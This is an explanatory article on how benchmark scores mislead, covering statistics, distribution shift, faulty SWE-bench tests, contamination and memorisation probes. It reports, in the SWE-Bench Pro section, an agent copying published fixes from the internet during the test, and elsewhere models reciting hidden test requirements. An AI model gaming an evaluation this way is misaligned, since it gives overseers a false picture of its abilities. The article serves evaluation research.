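# Why benchmark scores can mislead about what a model has learned, and how stress tests under changed conditions help

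## What a benchmark score measures and what is inferred from it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, which researchers use to score and compare models. In MNIST, a simple example released in 1998, the model has to name the handwritten digit in each of a set of small greyscale images. Its score is its accuracy, the share of images it names correctly, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so MNIST is no longer useful for comparing good models.

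Benchmarks became the standard way to judge progress after the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA had spent years funding research that made grand promises about translation and vision, and it needed a way to tell whether the work was advancing. It settled on shared data, concrete problems and a common score. Scores have since become more consequential, because companies use them to market new models and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

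Few people who read a benchmark score care about the particular items on the test. A high mark on school maths problems is interesting because it looks like evidence that the model can do maths, including on future problems worded by someone else. The score measures something narrower than robust competence, which is skill that holds up when the wording, setting, population or conditions change but the task stays the same.

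### The held-out test

A training program fits a machine-learning model to examples, called the training data. The model can do well on those examples by storing them, so its performance on them is weak evidence of any broader ability. As Moritz Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, "Anything goes on the training set." The usual remedy is to set some data aside before training and grade the model only on this held-out test data.

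In symbols, take a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ. Let ℓ be the penalty for an answer, say 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The benchmark gives the average penalty on the test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The quantity of interest is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over all the data the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which R̂ is a sound estimate of R. The test data must not have been used to build the model, the test items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

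*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover data from anywhere else. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example. A startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men had samples from patients, but blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so it collected donations from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits. Holding out a fifth of the samples would not have revealed the problem, because that fifth would also have consisted of old patients and young students.

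The idea is even harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They train on huge crawls of the internet, where most benchmarks are also published, and Hardt notes that evaluators neither know nor control what was in the training data. One model may outscore another only because its training prepared it better for the test. One response is to keep the test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has launched a programme that runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment. Hardt also thinks benchmarks have driven the field's progress despite their flaws, largely because rankings of models carry over to new data better than the scores do.

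### The chain from a score to a claim

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and found the same failures repeatedly. They treat a benchmark result as the start of a chain of reasoning that ends in a claim about the real world. For a single score, the chain runs roughly as follows.

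1. The grades are right. The answer key is correct and the grading program accepts every good answer, which is not a given: the hidden tests in some coding benchmarks reject programs that work.
2. The model's training data did not contain the test items or their answers. Where it did, researchers speak of contamination.
3. Nobody picked the result for its luck. The best of fifty attempts owes part of its lead to chance.
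4. The items represent the skill, and the model cannot get them right by a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer on the benchmark but has nothing to do with the skill.
5. The conditions of use resemble the test.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Even if the startup's samples had correct diagnoses, no answers had leaked, and the classifier was not a lucky pick from many, the score would still have been worthless for real patients. The image benchmark CIFAR-100 had a different defect. Liao and colleagues cite a check that found 10% of its test images had duplicates in the training set. When the duplicates were removed, models' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

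Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Inferences from low scores also need assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in the lives of young people, and every model did badly. Some concluded that lives are fundamentally unpredictable, which follows only if more ordinary explanations can be ruled out, such as too small a sample or important facts that nobody had recorded.

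### What an error bar covers

A careful report puts an error bar on a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose the test items are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would vary from draw to draw. For items graded right or wrong, with a score s on n items, it is

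SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

If a model gets 70% on 500 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 66% to 74%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in only 588 related groups, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Miller found that the proper standard error on DROP was about three times the naive one. If the 500 items in the example were as strongly correlated, the interval would run from about 58% to 82%.

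Comparisons between models need even more care because both scores are uncertain. If two models score near 70%, each on its own set of 500 items, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same items and comparing them question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Published rankings are often less precise than they appear. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

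The width of a confidence interval also depends on which accuracy it describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider pool of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it doesn't include uncertainty from sampling the questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

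The interval of 66% to 74% reflects only chance in the draw of items, so it does not support any of the steps in inferring what the model has learned from its score. It is calculated from just the score and the number of items, so a model that had memorised 70% of the answer key would get the same interval as one that had worked out 70% of the answers. The interval also does not account for errors in the answer key, lucky guesses, unrepresentative items or changed conditions. A larger test with the same defects would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

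### When use differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets later. Write x for the input, y for the right answer and p(x, y) for how often each pair occurs. That joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes three kinds of shift by which of these changes.

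In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but it looks different from the photographs the model was trained on.

In label shift, the mix of answers, p(y), changes, while what each class looks like, p(x|y), does not. In diagnosis, for example, diseases become more or less common while their symptoms stay the same. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without it do. If half of a clinic's patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a cough has it, p(y|x), is 89%. If only 5% have flu, the probability is 30%. A model that diagnoses flu from a cough therefore goes from being mostly right about coughing patients to being mostly wrong. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*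 (2023) also shows that p(y|x) changes under label shift.

Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x), typically because people start to mean something different by a label. Americans call the same fizzy drink by different names in different regions, so a label that is correct in one state is odd in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates this the hardest kind of shift to deal with, since the model can't learn about the change from its training data. In an extreme example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, everyone decides overnight that cats are dogs and dogs are cats. Every label flips, but the pictures stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the pictures alone.

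Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. An ordinary held-out test uses in-distribution data by design, so it cannot show how a model would perform on out-of-distribution data. A stress test deliberately changes or worsens the conditions to see whether the model still performs well. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a way to check an explicit statement of how a model should behave, using inputs designed to reveal whether the model behaves differently.

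### Construct validity

The problem of judging whether test items represent a skill is older than AI. Nobody can measure reasoning directly, the way they can measure height. Psychologists had the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, and they call such a quantity a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

One way to look for evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity). Those scores should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If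 maths scores correlated just as closely with scores on a history quiz, the maths tests might be measuring general test-taking ability.

The largest survey of how benchmark makers handle these issues is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims its makers drew from the results.

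Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. For 12.3%, all the items came from whatever datasets were easily available, and for another 27.0%, some did. For example, a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, will contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

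Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but that figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of other benchmarks of similar abilities, the obvious way to look for convergent validity.

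The count of papers that report a statistical test is more reliable than the count of papers with contested definitions, because it is fairly easy to establish whether a paper reports a test, while whether a definition is contested is a matter of opinion. Only 46 of the papers were read independently by two reviewers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that may matter more than those in the sample.

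Bean and colleagues also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, though contamination has probably raised scores over the years. They are less sure that its scores measure logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators say the problems are hard partly because they require reading comprehension, and a single score cannot separate that skill from reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires, so that a wrong answer could be evidence about one or the other.

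## Faulty tests and leaked answers

A score supports a claim about skill only if the grades are right and the model's training data did not contain the answers. Both conditions have failed in SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks that several groups have audited closely. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned one version and recommended another, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later. Engineers have since spent hundreds of hours repairing the second version.

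### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. For each task, someone had reported a problem, called an issue, and a developer had fixed it with a code change, called a patch. The developer also supplied tests to check the patch. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests.

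As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the grading program applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set already passes on the old code, so a failure after the patch is applied means the patch broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

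The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, drew on 12 Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct patches, and some issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model. Even after this check, the tests may reject patches that solve an issue equally well, because developers wrote them to confirm that one particular patch works.

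### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by faults in the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests were too strict, in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

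A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, had tests that were too strict. The task was to make pylint's diagrams show the declared type of a variable. The developer's patch happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue describing the task never mentions it. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name therefore crashes the tests before they check anything.

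In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. The developer's patch fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem described but failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If the other tasks were sound and nobody could pass the faulty ones without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that limit, and a model could score much higher only by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

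Some of the models did seem to remember the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1. Passing a task like this is better evidence that the model has seen the project's later history than that it can program well.

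### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds written requirements to each issue. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review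 covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

As in the earlier audit, the reviewers found tests that were too strict and requirements missing from the instructions. They also found misleading instructions and tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The February audit was unlikely to find many weak tests because it started from tasks that a model kept failing, and weak tests make a task easier to pass.

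Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the results of both audits without listing which tasks were faulty. Without that list, other people could not recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail with any requirements the tests assume, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

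*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) describes a full repair of the benchmark. The team reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults. They did not change tests to match instructions, because that would change what the benchmark measures. When they reworded an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the developer's patch. The team kept the new wording only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

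| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or its environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

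The 480 tasks in the table are 66% of the benchmark, more than double OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests. A task can need such a change even if it never produced a wrong grade. The last round of audits by Dan and colleagues flagged 200 tasks, or 27%, close to OpenAI's estimate.

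Scores rose after the repair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. One of the repaired tasks asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required an application without a readable name to appear as "Sample", but a model that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before, but all five in the comparison solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, so they had already been able to write the program.

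Correcting wrong grades accounts for only part of the rise. Discarding tasks that models tended to fail also raises the average, and fuller instructions leave less for the model to work out. The near-perfect scores make the benchmark almost useless for ranking the leading models. Dan and colleagues picked out 51 harder tasks, on which the 11 systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not separate the top four.

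### Patches that pass and should not

Tests can also accept wrong answers. One task that Dan and colleagues discarded requires a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from computing them again. Its tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. Other tasks include the answer in the question. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier manual check of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues. They found that for about a third of the successful patches, the solution was already in the issue or its comments.

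The best evidence on how useful passing patches are comes from a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined whether project maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, would accept them. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which together supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. Nearly all of the patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

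Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, and their standards can shift over the years. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have a corrected rate of 50%.

The corrected rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise. The correction assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones, which is hard to check. However, METR got a similar result with a more lenient standard that counted any patch the maintainers rated more than 80% of the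 way to acceptable.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: some did not do what the issue asked, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many patches of the first two kinds. But a patch with bad style may still work, in which case the grading program was correct to pass it. METR's result therefore measures the share of passing patches that are not ready to use, which is larger than the share that were graded wrongly.

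METR concludes that a score of 60% does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues on its own. It does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR notes that the models had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review, and that better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models might do better.

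METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work, mainly because they sampled different tasks. METR also had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Those tasks are more likely to have faulty tests, because skill alone isn't enough to pass a faulty test. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check in three projects, and older models fail many tasks simply because their patches are wrong.

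OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a good patch, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected one in a particular case. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

### How answers get into training data

A model can train on SWE-bench's answers even if nobody copies the benchmark, because the issues, patches and release notes are on public websites and many companies train models on public code. Other leaks happen later, when developers assemble smaller, specialised training datasets. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. One dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles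 on which Olmo's developers had reported its score. The developers have since fixed the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for test items that had leaked into training data with different wording. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems they checked from the competition site CodeForces. The MBPP result is partly due to how common the exercises are. One of them is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of code is likely to include.

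The duplicates can still distort a score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a similar comparison test did not improve, but Olmo 3 was close to chance on that test, so this is weak evidence that the model learned nothing more general. On other benchmarks the effect was smaller or less even.

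Companies know that their models have seen test items. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026 and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote to Claude Opus 4.7's results.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for long stretches of text that also appear in test items. Developers do this, then delete the matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Only people with access to the training data can run this search, and for most leading models only the developer has that access.

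Checks for text overlap also miss reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues took the semantic duplicates they had found and ran several companies' published filters on them. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the methods removed about 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has filtered its data when most of these duplicates are still there.

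A check that finds no contamination can also go out of date, because a later web crawl may pick up the benchmark (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### Asking the model to recite

People without access to the training data can still test whether a model has memorized benchmark items. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a simple recall probe in which the evaluator gives the model the first 60% of a problem and lets it continue. If the model completes the problem word for word, or gives the right answer from the partial text, the problem was probably in its training data.

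OpenAI used a more persistent version in its February audit. It gave GPT-5 the description, patch and tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to draw out the details. Another model judged how much new information each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Staff then read the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change a developer had made from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and patch, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

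These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI gives no rates, so the probes do not show how much memory had raised any model's score. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does give rates. Experts revealed each issue to a model a little at a time and noted whether it produced details it had not yet been told. Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified. That figure includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which it might know from general familiarity with a popular project. A firmer figure is the share of tasks for which a model could recall part of the patch or the tests, which was more than 18%.

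Recall is easiest to see in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a question, and stop it after the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) instead let four base models keep writing. After solving a problem from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test with their official solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's text matched the whole question and the official answer. By this standard, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into the ERNIE model, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

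They then recomputed the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, the ERNIE model dropped from 85.2 to 68.6 and went from first to last among the four models, while the DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are best read as lower bounds. On HumanEval, for example, the ERNIE model fell from 100% to under 4%, but it could surely have solved some of the problems it had memorised without having seen them.

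*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which distinguishes leaks from tuning a model towards a test without seeing its answers, also reports recall of hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, is to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. According to an automatic judge, the model stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some of these rules may have been good guesses, since vocal ranges are in any harmony textbook, so they are weaker evidence of a leak than a copied misspelling.

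A model that can recite an answer doesn't necessarily rely on it. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, in separate sessions. On two tasks it produced the same patch all five times, within about six seconds and without any visible reasoning. On a third, whose code comment Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted to OpenAI, the newer model analysed the problem first and wrote a different patch each time. Nine tasks and one model are too few to show how common this is. Conversely, a model that refuses to recite a text, or can't, may still do better for having trained on it.

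### Statistical traces

Other detectors look for subtler signs in how well a model predicts text. Models tend to predict text they trained on better than new text, and a small difference can become visible over hundreds of items. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three such detectors on 25 models, using data for which they mostly knew whether the model had trained on it. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

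Each detector had its own weakness. One compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has certainly not seen, but differences in style between the two produced false signs of training. Another generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark is too small to train a good generator. The third gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

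When a detector finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the detector may be too weak to tell. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items a detector needs. Let α be the fraction of the benchmark that leaked. Let e be the detector's strength, which is the gap between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen items. To catch a leak 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the detector needs roughly

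m ≈ (2.49 / (αe))²

items. Suppose a detector has a strength of 0.5. It needs about 2,500 items to find a leak that affects a tenth of a benchmark. On a test with 500 tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, it would reliably notice a leak only if at least 22% of the tasks were affected. Shihab and colleagues found the formula inaccurate when it calls for only a small number of items, so it is a rough guide. It also assumes that the auditors have comparable sets of items that they know the model has and has not seen, and with commercial models they rarely do.

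### Newer items

Evaluators can avoid much of this investigation by using tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming competitions and records their dates, so evaluators can grade a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do the same with GitHub issues. If a model does much better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised the old ones.

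However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that a gap between scores on an old benchmark and a new one does not by itself measure memorisation, since the new tasks may be harder. New tasks can also have faulty tests. The refreshed benchmarks need new tasks regularly, because each batch becomes available for training once it is public. Chen and colleagues note that these benchmarks are also small and cover a narrower range of issues. They prefer instead to disguise old code repositories so that models cannot recognise them.

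Another option is to write new tasks for existing code. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 284 such tasks, including requests to reorganise code or write tests for it. They compared the models' submissions with the reference solutions on two of the three types of task and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. The code is public, however, so models may still have learned a lot about the projects.

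### A newly written twin

The cleanest comparison is between an old test and a new one built to match it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new test built to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem independently, and the team discarded problems with conflicting answers. It kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

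The comparison works only if the two tests are equally difficult, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

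Some of the 2024 models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, including almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the most overfitted models could do real arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The strongest models may have overfit so little because their makers filtered the training data better, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the old problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models.

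Leaked problems do not fully explain the score drops that did occur. Models that were better at predicting GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models was not especially good at predicting the text. It was trained with a program that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this program passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed almost no overfitting.

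A twin benchmark such as GSM1k can also miss gains that are limited to one style of problem. In the MuSR experiment, training on versions of some items raised scores just as much on unseen items from the same benchmark. If that happened with GSM8K, a model would do equally well on GSM1k, whose problems are in the same style, and both scores would overstate its general ability in school maths. A small drop on a twin is good evidence that a model has not just memorised answers, but weaker evidence that its skill extends to problems of a different style.

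### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can look up an answer during a test even if it has never seen that answer before. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access, it solved only 237 of those tasks. About a third of these successes depended on looking up the fix. For the rest, the model could produce a passing patch without help, which the copying had hidden.

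SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, produced similar results. Dan and colleagues report that blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 are a rough estimate of how many results change by chance between runs, and 186 is far more.

It is much easier to prevent a model from looking up answers than from recalling them from training. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent can connect only to the model that drives it, and the grading program tests its patch in a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. But the fixes for all 642 tasks were public before the current models were trained, so some of Claude Opus 5's 99.4% score may still come from memory.

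## Choosing the best result from many tries

Trying many models on a test and reporting only the best score can inflate the result, even if the grading is correct and no answers have leaked. Each score is the model's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items happened to be in the test. The model with the highest score probably got there partly because the items happened to suit it, so its score is too high on average. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and truthfully reports the best score makes this mistake, as does an investor who picks a trading strategy for its results on past data.

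### The size of the error

Suppose N models are equally good, and their scores have independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the largest error is approximately

σ[(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64. The Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ, is about 0.577, and the base of natural logarithms, e, is about 2.718.

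If 20 models that would each get 70% of items right in the long run are tested on 500 items, the standard error σ of each score is about 2.05 percentage points. The expression in square brackets is 0.423 × 1.64 + 0.577 × 2.09, or about 1.9, so the winner's score is on average about 3.9 points too high, close to 74%. About 40% of the time, the usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score lies entirely above the true value of 70%.

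| Models tried | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of tries and shrinks faster as the test gets larger. With 5,000 items instead of 500, the winning score from 20 tries would be only about 1.2 points too high. The excess is also smaller when some of the models really are better than others, because more of the winner's lead then comes from skill. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but it is a mistake to treat its winning score as an estimate of its accuracy. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new items.

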